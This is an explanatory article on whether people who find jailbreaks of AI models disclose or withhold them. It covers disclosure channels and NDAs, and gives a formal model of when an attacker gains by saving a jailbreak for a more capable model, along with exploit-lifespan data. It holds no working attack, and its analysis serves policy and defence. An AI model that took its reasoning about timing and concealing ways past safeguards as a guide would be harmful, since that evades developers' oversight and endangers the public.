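# Withholding and disclosing ways past AI safeguards

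## What it means to withhold a way past AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, such as working code for a cyberattack or guidance on making a weapon. A jailbreak is a technique that gets the model to give that help anyway. Some people who find jailbreaks publish them or report them to the model's developer. Others use them, sell them or say nothing. Withholding a jailbreak means telling neither the developer nor the public about it while it still works, whatever the reason.

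Secrecy matters because developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make this point from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. A jailbreak that nobody reports stays open until someone else finds it or a change to the model happens to close it. Governments have long stockpiled software flaws, keeping them secret to use later. It is an open question whether anyone is doing the same with jailbreaks and waiting for more capable models.

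### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers around Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers (smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful), and searches past use for patterns of misuse. Each layer misses some misuse, and the company relies on the combination. Even so, it thinks that making any model fully jailbreak-proof is probably impossible.

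Anthropic sets its classifiers to block dangerous requests and much of what it calls a safety margin, the probably harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers without unlocking anything dangerous. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks requests in this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

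*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines a universal jailbreak slightly differently, as a technique that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Under each definition, a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in at least one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes several steps, and someone with a narrow jailbreak may get help with one step but be refused at the next.

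Universal jailbreaks are much scarcer in some models than in others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds in two of the four leading models it tested. CNAS reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the defences Anthropic had built by January 2026 and found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. When a universal jailbreak takes that much work to find, its owner has more reason to think before giving it away.

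### Why a more capable model raises the value

A jailbreak unlocks only what a model can already do, so its usefulness to an attacker depends on the model's abilities. Those can change quickly from one model to the next. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first restricted to roughly 50 organisations, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while the company's previous flagship managed two. Neither result involved a jailbreak, but the figures indicate what an attacker might have gained by completely bypassing each model's safeguards.

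Withholding a way past a model's safeguards matters to the extent that the model offers attackers more than they can get freely elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks scores how far a technique takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could obtain it. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021, when no other tool could, and the scale rates this as serious. If a present-day model finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner now detects it.

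A jailbreak that works only on today's model loses value as free tools catch up. It gains value only if it also works on the model's successors, which is far from certain because developers tend to guard stronger models more tightly. According to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026), OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's security help to code review and patching after tests showed that the model could develop attacks, including two on previously unknown flaws. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* weighs these pressures and concludes that a patient attacker often has reason to wait.

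### What a finder can do, and who the finders are

The most direct choice is to use the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. But using a jailbreak can make it stop working, because defenders notice it and block it. An older example comes from phone security, where a jailbreak is software that removes the maker's restrictions from a device. The researcher Pwn20wnd told VICE that iPhones were getting more secure every year because Apple learned from public jailbreaks and from attacks it found in the wild.

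Someone who finds a way past an AI's safeguards can also sell it. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) recorded discussion on hidden forums of jailbreaks for Fable 5 in the week after its release. ZeroFox, a company that monitors such forums, called these jailbreaks "alleged". That caution is sensible, because a seller has every reason to exaggerate and a buyer cannot easily check a jailbreak without being shown it.

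Publishing a technique gives it to everyone at once, including attackers, who can use it until the developer reacts. Some finders publish for the reputation. SecurityWeek covered one, known as Pliny the Liberator, who went public about Fable 5 shortly after its release. Academics also publish, sometimes with little benefit. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando complains that jailbreaks are turning into a competition like ImageNet, the image-recognition contest on which researchers long compared scores, and that they teach the field little about security.

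Reporting a flaw to the developer gives it a chance to fix the problem, and it may pay outside finders through a bug bounty programme. A report can also reach a government. In June 2026 US officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the export order that followed led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. CNAS wants the US government to set up a standing process to receive and test such reports.

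The finder can also keep the jailbreak, which is the only choice that leaves all the others open. Someone who stays quiet today can still sell the jailbreak next month or report it next year, but after publishing it they would have no secret to sell. A finder with no plan may keep a jailbreak for that reason alone.

The possible holders want different things. Criminals mostly want money quickly. States can wait longer, and some already run agencies that collect secret software flaws. Independent researchers range from hobbyists to academics, and many want credit or payment. Professional evaluators hold techniques because their job is to find them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that the team has jailbroken every model it has tried to test, although one took more than seven hours. Security companies hold techniques too, and a company that sells protection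 against jailbreaks may have a large private collection. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, found that 11 of its entries worked on Fable 5, compared with 130 on the earlier Claude Opus 4.7.

### Four kinds of withholding

An outsider cannot tell a jailbreak that someone is saving for an attack from one that a researcher is legally barred from discussing. The two cases differ in who already knows about the jailbreak and what would cause it to be revealed.

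**Saving for later use.** The holder plans to use the technique but keeps it from the developer while waiting for a better moment, perhaps a stronger model or a more valuable target. The secrecy ends when the holder uses the technique or someone else finds it independently, which is called rediscovery. This is stockpiling in the strict sense. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* calls it "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling, but this is the author's judgement and is not based on a known case.

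A researcher may stay silent about a jailbreak because of a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars them from revealing their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how OpenAI and Anthropic attach NDAs to their bounties for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's terms, researchers can't disclose even flaws that the company has already fixed, unless it consents. The developer knows about the flaw and can act on it, but governments, the public and rival developers may not know, even though the same technique may work on the rivals' models.

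A researcher may tell the developers about a way past their safeguards and still decide that the full details are too dangerous to publish. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language-model systems, took this approach. The researchers contacted the affected providers and published a cleaned-up account that made the problem public but left out the method. They reserved the full transcripts for those providers and, in confidence, for peer reviewers. They also proposed a cryptographic check that would let an auditor confirm that everyone had received the same unaltered files.

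Some people who find a jailbreak would report it but have nowhere to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Researchers may also fear legal action from the developer, because probing a model for harmful answers breaks its terms of use. Developers could prevent much of this withholding by providing a working contact address and promising not to sue, but neither step would stop an attacker from saving a technique for later use.

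The developer remains unaware of a jailbreak only when the person who found it is saving it for later use or has no way to report it. When people withhold a jailbreak because of an NDA or out of restraint, they keep it from others, which may be good or bad, but at least one party that could fix the flaw knows about it. Counting every undisclosed jailbreak as part of a stockpile would therefore badly overstate the number of attackers waiting to use one.

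### Zero-days, embargoes and coordinated disclosure

Most of the vocabulary for secret flaws comes from software security. A zero-day is a software vulnerability for which the maker has no fix, usually because it does not know that the flaw exists. Such flaws can go unnoticed for many years. Schneier on Security's list of Mythos discoveries includes a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. A secret jailbreak resembles a zero-day, except that it exploits the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests that a model has learned from examples, rather than a particular mistake in code that a programmer can correct. CNAS points out that no model learns such a boundary perfectly. A repair may stop one technique and miss a close variant. But if the developer runs the model on its own servers, a repair protects all users at once, without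 their having to install anything. This is not possible with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their misuse is also harder to prevent and to trace, as IISD (2026) notes in its summary of that year's *International AI Safety Report*.

An embargo is the agreed period during which a reported flaw is kept from the public so that the maker can fix it. In software it traditionally lasts a few months, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that the finder could still tell other affected parties in private during that time. A long embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, and embargoes depend on the finder trusting the maker to act quickly. Mysk's *Thoughts on Responsible Disclosure* (2026) describes a case where that trust was gone. Mysk found leaks that undermined the privacy of its own product, Psylo, and traced them to Apple's browser engine. It refused to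 keep the discovery private for months, citing another privacy flaw that Apple addressed about 13 months after outsiders reported it in June 2025.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, the maker gets a limited time to fix it, and then the finder publishes. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, the practice developed over three decades, and US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must now have policies for receiving such reports. A neutral coordinator can help. The CERT Coordination Center, at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has taken reports and brokered fixes between companies since 1988. Coordination gets harder when one flaw affects several AI systems, as when a universal jailbreak works on models from different developers. A company that fixes and announces the flaw early may then expose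 the customers of a slower one.

### Why the evidence is thin

If a government held a universal jailbreak and never used it, the developer's logs would show nothing unusual, and researchers would see no sign that it existed. Similarly, when someone finds a very old software bug, nobody can tell from its age whether an attacker had known about it for years.

The known cases are also a biased sample. They come from people who wanted attention, companies with something to sell, evaluators free to publish, and attackers who were caught. 0DIN remarked that one Fable 5 jailbreak made the headlines while its catalogue held eleven, and outsiders know about the eleven only because the company chose to advertise them. A careful attacker has no motive to advertise. Techniques that work well and that few people know are therefore the most likely to stay out of the record, and they are also the ones that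 matter most to the question of stockpiling.

Even very large data sets can miss techniques that people withhold. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations and found that the attempts were not significantly more complex, both in specialist jailbreaking communities and among general users. It inferred that the limits of human ingenuity constrain attacks in practice, and argued against the idea of an escalating arms race. The finding is good evidence about people who try jailbreaks in conversations that researchers can collect, but weak evidence about a group that tests a technique sparingly and then withholds it, because that group contributes almost nothing to the data.

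The same gap also tempts people to make the opposite mistake and infer a hidden stockpile of jailbreaks from a lack of evidence. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that observed attacks are only those that people are willing to reveal today, and that observers may therefore be overestimating current safeguards. That is a fair warning about the sample, but there would also be no record if nobody were saving jailbreaks, so an empty record is not evidence of a stockpile. Any evidence for one has to be indirect, starting with whether attackers would benefit from waiting.

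## The argument that attackers are saving jailbreaks for better models

An attacker gains by saving a jailbreak if AI models' usefulness for misuse grows faster than the jailbreak's chance of working falls. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a Substack essay from July 2026, presents this comparison as a short calculation. Its author is a researcher with forthcoming work on attacks that coordinate AI agents. The acknowledgements include Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

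The essay's claim that some attackers are already saving jailbreaks is based on this reasoning and the author's judgement, not on observed cases. The author also claims that many capable groups have not yet started looking for jailbreaks because today's models are too weak for their purposes. Either claim could be true without the other.

### The calculation

Suppose an attacker has one strong jailbreak and must choose how many months, Δ, to wait before using it. The best choice depends on the jailbreak's half-life, h, and the capability doubling time, τ. The half-life is the time after which the jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working. The capability doubling time is the time in which a chosen measure of model capability doubles.

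The chance that the jailbreak still works after a wait of Δ is 2^(−Δ/h), where h is its half-life. With a half-life of 12 months, the chance is 50% after one year and 25% after two. The author assumes it could fail because the developer improves its classifiers, somebody else finds and reports it, or it does not carry over to a new model.

A jailbreak that still works after the wait is worth 1 + Δ/τ, where 1 is its value today and Δ/τ is the number of times capability doubles during the wait. The author assumes that each doubling adds a fixed amount to the profit rather than doubling it. In the essay's example, a jailbreak that earns $100 in illicit profit today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two.

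Multiplying the chance by the value gives the expected value of waiting:

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The attacker should keep waiting as long as the value grows faster, in proportion, than the chance of survival shrinks. The value grows at a proportional rate of 1/(τ + Δ) a month, which slows as the wait gets longer. The chance of survival shrinks at a constant rate of (ln 2)/h, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The two rates are equal when τ + Δ = h/ln 2, so the best wait is:

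Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

The zero is there because the wait can't be negative. The essay uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, and at that rate waiting is worthwhile only if a jailbreak's half-life is longer than about 3.0 months. An attacker whose jailbreaks usually stop working sooner than that does better to use each one immediately.

| Half-life | Best wait | Chance the jailbreak still works by then | Expected value, compared with immediate use |
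|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 times |

Waiting is risky even when it raises the average value of a jailbreak. With a 12-month half-life, an attacker who follows the formula will probably lose the jailbreak before using it, and waiting is worthwhile only because a jailbreak that survives is worth four times as much. With a six-month half-life, waiting brings an average gain of about 22% but a 40% chance of ending up with nothing, a risk that a cautious group might well decline.

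The 60-month row matches the median survival the essay cites for secret software exploits, roughly five years. If jailbreaks lasted as long, the best wait would be almost seven years, but that result depends on capability doubling 19 more times, which is growth of more than 500,000 times. The formula is more believable for waits of a few months, which require much weaker assumptions about the future.

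### How fast capabilities double

The 4.3-month figure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The essay uses the post-2023 trend in these horizons. Over the whole period since 2019, METR (2026) found a longer doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months. At that rate, the break-even half-life rises to about 4.5 months, and an attacker whose jailbreak has a six-month half-life would gain only about 4% by waiting, instead of 22%.

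The newest models are hard to place on either trend. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measuring this progress is becoming more difficult. The 4.3 months is therefore best read as an estimate of the trend up to early 2026.

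Errors in METR's human timings probably do not change that estimate much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. Individual time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would put the break-even half-life between about 2.7 and 3.3 months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people time the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

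A bigger doubt is that the test tasks may not resemble an attacker's work. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of this gap does not affect the attacker's decision, because the formula uses only the growth rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated horizons did.

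An attacker's targets are messy too, so a jailbroken model's usefulness may grow more slowly than its test results. If that usefulness took a year to double, waiting would be worthwhile only for jailbreaks with a half-life above 8.3 months.

### Changing the assumptions

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that value grows linearly, which the author accepts could be wrong in either direction. If value instead doubles whenever capability does, the expected value of waiting becomes 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h), and there is no longer a best date. The attacker should wait indefinitely if the half-life is longer than the doubling time, because each extra month raises the expected value, and should use the jailbreak at once if it is shorter. The break-even half-life also rises from 3.0 to 4.3 months, because a doubling curve climbs more slowly at first than a straight line that reaches the same value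 after 4.3 months.

No real attacker waits for ever, and for many the value of a saved jailbreak stops growing early. A fraudster, for example, needs a model good enough for the fraud and gains little from a better one. If the value levels off once it has doubled, the best wait is at most 4.3 months. Even with a five-year half-life, waiting would then multiply the expected value by only 1.9 instead of 7.8.

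A group whose only goal requires something no current model can do gains nothing from using a jailbreak today, so it loses nothing by waiting, however soon the jailbreak is likely to stop working. The argument that attackers are saving jailbreaks is most convincing for such a group, and much less convincing for criminals who can already profit from today's models.

Free models also improve while the attacker waits. If they stay a fixed number of months behind the guarded models, a jailbreak's advantage over free models is constant under the straight-line formula, and the attacker would gain nothing by waiting. Waiting helps only if the guarded models pull further ahead, or if value grows faster than a straight line.

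Impatience has the same effect as an extra risk of losing the jailbreak. If a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, a state that values money 10% less for each year of delay would still wait almost 11 months, compared with 13 if it were perfectly patient. A criminal group that values profit half as much for every six months of delay should wait only about six weeks.

Rivals also shorten the best wait, so a holder who suspects that others have the same jailbreak has a reason to use it before they do. The half-life already includes the chance that somebody else finds the jailbreak and reports it. But a rival may use it instead, and the developer may then notice and close it. If that risk is as large as all the others combined, a 12-month half-life becomes six months and the best wait falls from 13 months to 4.4.

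The formula also treats the risk of failure as spread evenly over time, but the release the attacker is waiting for is also a likely time for the jailbreak to fail. If the risk is concentrated there, the decision is simpler. Waiting for a model that will be twice as useful is worthwhile if the jailbreak has more than a 50% chance of working on it, and for a model four times as useful the threshold falls to 25%.

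Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* offers some evidence about whether a saved jailbreak will still work on later models. Across the models his team tested, scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Greater capability alone does not seem to close jailbreaks, which helps an attacker who is saving one. But the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which Davies credits to the developers' effort and investment. An attacker therefore has to predict how much effort and money a developer will put into safeguards, which is harder to extrapolate from a trend than capability is.

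An attacker with several jailbreaks can use a weaker one now and save the best for later. Having several also makes waiting safer. With a 12-month half-life, one jailbreak has a 47% chance of lasting 13 months, while the chance that at least one of three lasts that long is 85%. The 85% figure assumes that they fail independently, but a new classifier could close all three at once, and using the weaker one might help the developer build that classifier.

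The essay's calculation also assumes that the attacker must choose between using the jailbreak now and having it later. The attacker can do both if the developer never notices, or notices and fails to respond, and the author concedes that new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. Withholding makes sense only to the extent that using a jailbreak risks losing it, and an older analysis of cyberattacks measures this kind of risk.

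### Axelrod and Iliev on when to strike

In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) ask when a state should use a secret means of getting into a rival's computers, which they call a resource. A resource's persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does not use it. Its stealth, S, is the same chance if its owner does use it. A jailbreak with a 12-month half-life would have a persistence of 0.5. The essay has no term for stealth.

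The owner knows the stakes today, s, but does not know what they will be next year, only how likely the various levels are. It therefore sets a threshold, T, and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. G(T) is the average gain from each use under that policy. The last quantity, w, reflects the preference for gains now over gains later, and Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9 a year. The value of the resource, V, is then:

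V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The first part covers years in which the stakes are high enough. The owner collects the gain and keeps a resource that has survived with probability S. The second part covers the other years, in which the owner gains nothing but keeps a resource that has survived with probability P. Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

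Persistence and stealth have opposite effects on a single year's decision. Using the resource brings s now plus a future worth wSV, while holding it brings a future worth wPV. The owner should therefore use it when s is greater than w(P − S)V. P − S is the extra risk that comes from use. High persistence makes that risk larger, because the owner has more to lose, and so favours waiting, while high stealth makes it smaller and favours use. If the two are equal, use adds no risk and the owner has no reason to wait.

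Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a fair die that sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. They first set stealth at half of persistence. If persistence is 0.1, the owner should use the resource every year, even for a stake of 1. If persistence is 1.0, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher. When persistence is instead fixed at 0.8, the owner should wait for at least a 3 if stealth is 0.1, and use the resource every time if stealth is 0.8.

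Waiting is also more worthwhile when a few rare events matter far more than ordinary ones, as in war. When the stakes never change, it is best to use the resource as soon and for as long as possible. Axelrod and Iliev's example is criminals who profit from stolen credit card details. The essay gives even these criminals a reason to wait, because a better AI model could make the same crime more profitable. A state could have both motives and hold a jailbreak until models improve, then until a crisis comes.

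Stealth probably differs a great deal between AI models. On a model that the developer hosts, each use of a jailbreak risks discovery. On a private copy of an open-weight model, stealth and persistence are both close to 1, so the attacker gains nothing by saving the jailbreak. The argument for withholding therefore applies mainly to models that developers host and monitor. Even on those models, an attacker has to try a saved jailbreak on the latest release to know whether it still works, and each trial risks exposure.

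Axelrod and Iliev reason that a busy market in secret flaws leads more people to search for them, which makes each flaw more likely to be found twice. That lowers the flaws' persistence, so owners use them sooner and for smaller stakes. If the same holds for jailbreaks, more searching by outsiders would discourage attackers from saving them, though attackers would get some of the jailbreaks found.

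The four historical cases in the paper give the theory modest support. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, relied on four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low. It was also stealthy enough to avoid detection for 17 months, and its makers apparently used it as soon as they could. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was not very stealthy, but Iran presumably wanted to show quickly that it could respond to Stuxnet. Chinese military espionage used moderately stealthy tools when the stakes were ordinary, which makes sense if many targets are slow to notice or patch.

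The fourth case goes against the theory. In 2010 China halted exports of rare earths, materials needed for electronics, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines elsewhere, and China could not apply the same pressure again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for something more important. If they are right, a well-resourced state used a valuable one-time advantage too early. The essay's argument depends on attackers being strategic about timing, and this example shows that even a powerful state may not be.

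Axelrod and Iliev also estimated stealth, persistence and stakes after they knew what had happened, which makes a good fit easier to find. Soon after publication, a critic on a University of Kent blog objected that the method requires users to guess some probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure. The essay has the same weakness, because its conclusion depends on whether the half-life of a good private jailbreak is above or below about three months, and it includes no measurement of that half-life.

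### Groups that have not started looking

The essay's claim about groups that are not yet looking for jailbreaks does not depend on the half-life formula. According to the essay, some groups already have the skills to build strong jailbreaks, such as expertise in cybersecurity or in building software around language models, but see no reason to spend money finding them while models are too weak for their purposes. As models improve, these groups will start looking, and their attacks may be much stronger than those now public.

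A short half-life seriously weakens the claim that attackers are saving jailbreaks, but not the claim that they are keeping the expertise to find new ones. If jailbreaks last only a few weeks, a sensible group will not collect them years in advance. It will keep its experts and start searching shortly before it needs a result. Fixing every known jailbreak would do little to stop such a group, because its experts would still know how to look for others.

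A stockpile of jailbreaks could leak, or a member of the group could talk about it, but a group that has not begun its search has no jailbreaks for an investigator to find. This makes the claim hard to disprove at any given moment. But if the claim is true, skilled newcomers should appear as models become useful to them. After Claude Mythos's success with Firefox flaws, groups interested in hacking have less and less reason to stay out. If strong new attackers still fail to appear after several more generations of models, the claim will look much weaker.

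Some groups may also have good reasons to start looking for jailbreaks early. Practice on today's models builds skill, and an intelligence agency with a steady budget can afford to explore without an immediate return. Such an agency might hold a few jailbreaks that it found while learning, without planning to save them for a particular model.

### What withholding does to measures of safety

If capable attackers are holding back, counting known incidents makes safeguards look stronger than they are. Suppose ten jailbreaks work on a model and their owners use only two. The developer finds and blocks those two, and recorded attacks fall to zero, but the other eight still work. Those eight are likely to include the best ones, because under both theories a technique that keeps working for a long time is worth saving.

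Trends in observed conversations have the same limit. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* also found that users' attacks stayed about as toxic and complex over time while the models' answers became less toxic, and it interpreted this as a sign that safety mechanisms were improving. They may have improved, but groups that are waiting or have not yet begun did not test them.

This bias affects tests by professional evaluators less, because testers who invent their own attacks do not need criminals to reveal theirs. A result such as 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak is therefore informative even if every attacker is withholding jailbreaks. Tests still overstate the strength of safeguards if they mainly replay published jailbreaks, or if a determined state would bring more time and skill than the testers had. The second problem is worse if the strongest groups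 have not yet started attacking, because testers then have no recent example of what such a group can do.

Withholding jailbreaks would do the most harm where developers rely on observed attacks to improve their defences. They can use the misuse they detect to improve classifiers and block variants of known techniques. If a jailbreak stays unused until a stronger model is released, developers cannot learn from it beforehand and would first see it on a model that can do more damage. Several groups might also be waiting for the same release, so their attacks could come close together. In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev similarly warned governments not to judge their countries' vulnerability by the attacks they see when little is at stake.

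To discourage attackers from saving jailbreaks, a developer can try to shorten the half-life by paying outsiders to find jailbreaks or by changing safeguards often. With the essay's figures, cutting the half-life from 12 months to six reduces the best wait from 13 months to 4.4, and cutting it below three months removes the reason to wait. Some attackers would then use their jailbreaks sooner, which would mean more visible attacks in the short run. But those attacks would be on weaker models, and the developer could learn from them.

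## How long a secret technique keeps working

Secret software exploits have typically lasted for years, while the jailbreaks in one large catalogue seem to have lasted for weeks. An attacker who saves a jailbreak for a better model needs it to have a half-life of more than about three months, so whether this is likely to work depends on which group a secret jailbreak resembles more. Neither is a very close match, since the exploits targeted conventional software and the catalogued jailbreaks weren't secret.

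### RAND's collection of secret exploits

An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a software flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private group that the study calls BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of the group's researchers had worked for nation-states, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. BUSBY's records show how long each flaw stayed secret because they begin when the group's own researchers found it and kept quiet, whereas most data on software flaws begin when somebody reports the flaw.

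Ablon and Bogart tried to find out what had happened to each flaw by March 2016. They classed 66 as living, meaning the flaw was still in a current product and apparently nobody had made it public. Outsiders had exposed 75, usually through a security patch. Makers had removed 21 while rewriting code, apparently without noticing them. Another 13 were "immortal" because the maker no longer updated the product. BUSBY had revealed eight itself, and the status of 24 was uncertain.

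To estimate lifespans, Ablon and Bogart used the 127 exploits with a known discovery date that were either still secret or had been exposed by outsiders. About half were still secret when the study ended, so averaging the ages of only the exposed ones would have made exploits look too short-lived. They instead used the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method from medical research, which calculates the risk of exposure at each age from all the exploits still under observation at that age. By this estimate, a quarter were exposed within 1.5 years, half within 5.07 years and three quarters within 9.5 years. The average lifespan was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. Because some exploits were still secret, calculating that average required assuming that the risk of exposure stays constant.

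The type of flaw, the platform and whether the source code was public made no statistically significant difference to how long an exploit lasted, though a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. BUSBY had bought nine of the 207 exploits from outsiders. Outsiders later exposed seven of them, after just under a year and a half on average. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but when a group buys an exploit, at least the seller also knows about it.

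The study's other well-known figure is that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. On its own, that figure implies a much longer half-life. If 94.3% of the exploits survive each year, the half-life is the number of years h for which 0.943^h = 0.5:

h = ln 0.5 / ln 0.943 ≈ 11.8 years

This is more than double the 5.07 years estimated from the same collection. Much of the difference comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated the yearly rate. They divided the 14 years into 365-day windows, worked out the share of the stockpile that died in each window, and took the median. The result depends heavily on the length of the window. With 90-day windows the median is 0.87%, which implies a half-life of nearly 20 years, and with 30-day windows it is zero, which would imply that secrets never get out. Their stockpile also included rewritten and uncertain flaws, which the survival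 estimate left out.

The 5.07-year median is the better guide for someone deciding whether to wait, because it is measured from each exploit's discovery. It probably still overstates how long an exploit works against targets that keep their software up to date, because the estimate excludes the 21 flaws that were removed when the software's makers changed the code. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because of such changes, and that independent rediscovery was less common.

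### Higher estimates of rediscovery

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public and company records, instead of a private collection, to study 2,679 serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second party independently reported it before the fix came out. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report.

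The first version of the paper had higher rates. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted that they had relied on duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database, many of which came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice. After they checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points. They also withdrew an attempt to apply their rates to the flaws held by the US National Security Agency.

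The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. If 12.7% were a yearly loss, it would imply a half-life of 5.1 years, almost exactly RAND's median. For Android the half-life would be 2.8 years. But Herr and colleagues probably missed many rediscoveries, because they could observe them only between the report and the fix, which could be as little as a week apart. Bugs reported for a bounty may also be easier to find than those a skilled group keeps for itself. These biases work in opposite directions, and neither study can show which is larger.

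Some practitioners think exploits stop working sooner. Logan Brown, chief executive of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days for both attack and defence, told Motherboard that the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. Part of the difference may come from his company's practice. In 2016 Exodus announced it would tell makers about the flaws in its customer feed after 90 days, which would shorten the lives of many exploits that Brown sees. If the risk of failure is constant, an average life of one year means a half-life of about eight months.

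RAND's figures also come from a single supplier, which left out an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because they were too sensitive. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) calls the data small and possibly idiosyncratic, and adds that they measure how often flaws become public, while critics of government stockpiles worry about rival states that find the same flaw and keep it secret. Such silent rediscovery is a serious danger to the software's users but less of a problem for an attacker with a saved exploit, which keeps working until the rival exposes the flaw.

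Even Brown's estimate is well above three months. If private jailbreaks lasted as long as secret exploits, saving them would make sense under any of these estimates.

### Bug-hunting with AI in 2026

All these estimates date from before AI models could find software flaws in large numbers. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) reports counts published in August 2026 by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). Developers had been fixing about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities per release, but the number passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and 1,500 with Linux 7.2. Kroah-Hartman confirmed that the counts are of fixes, and many of the flaws may have been in the code for years.

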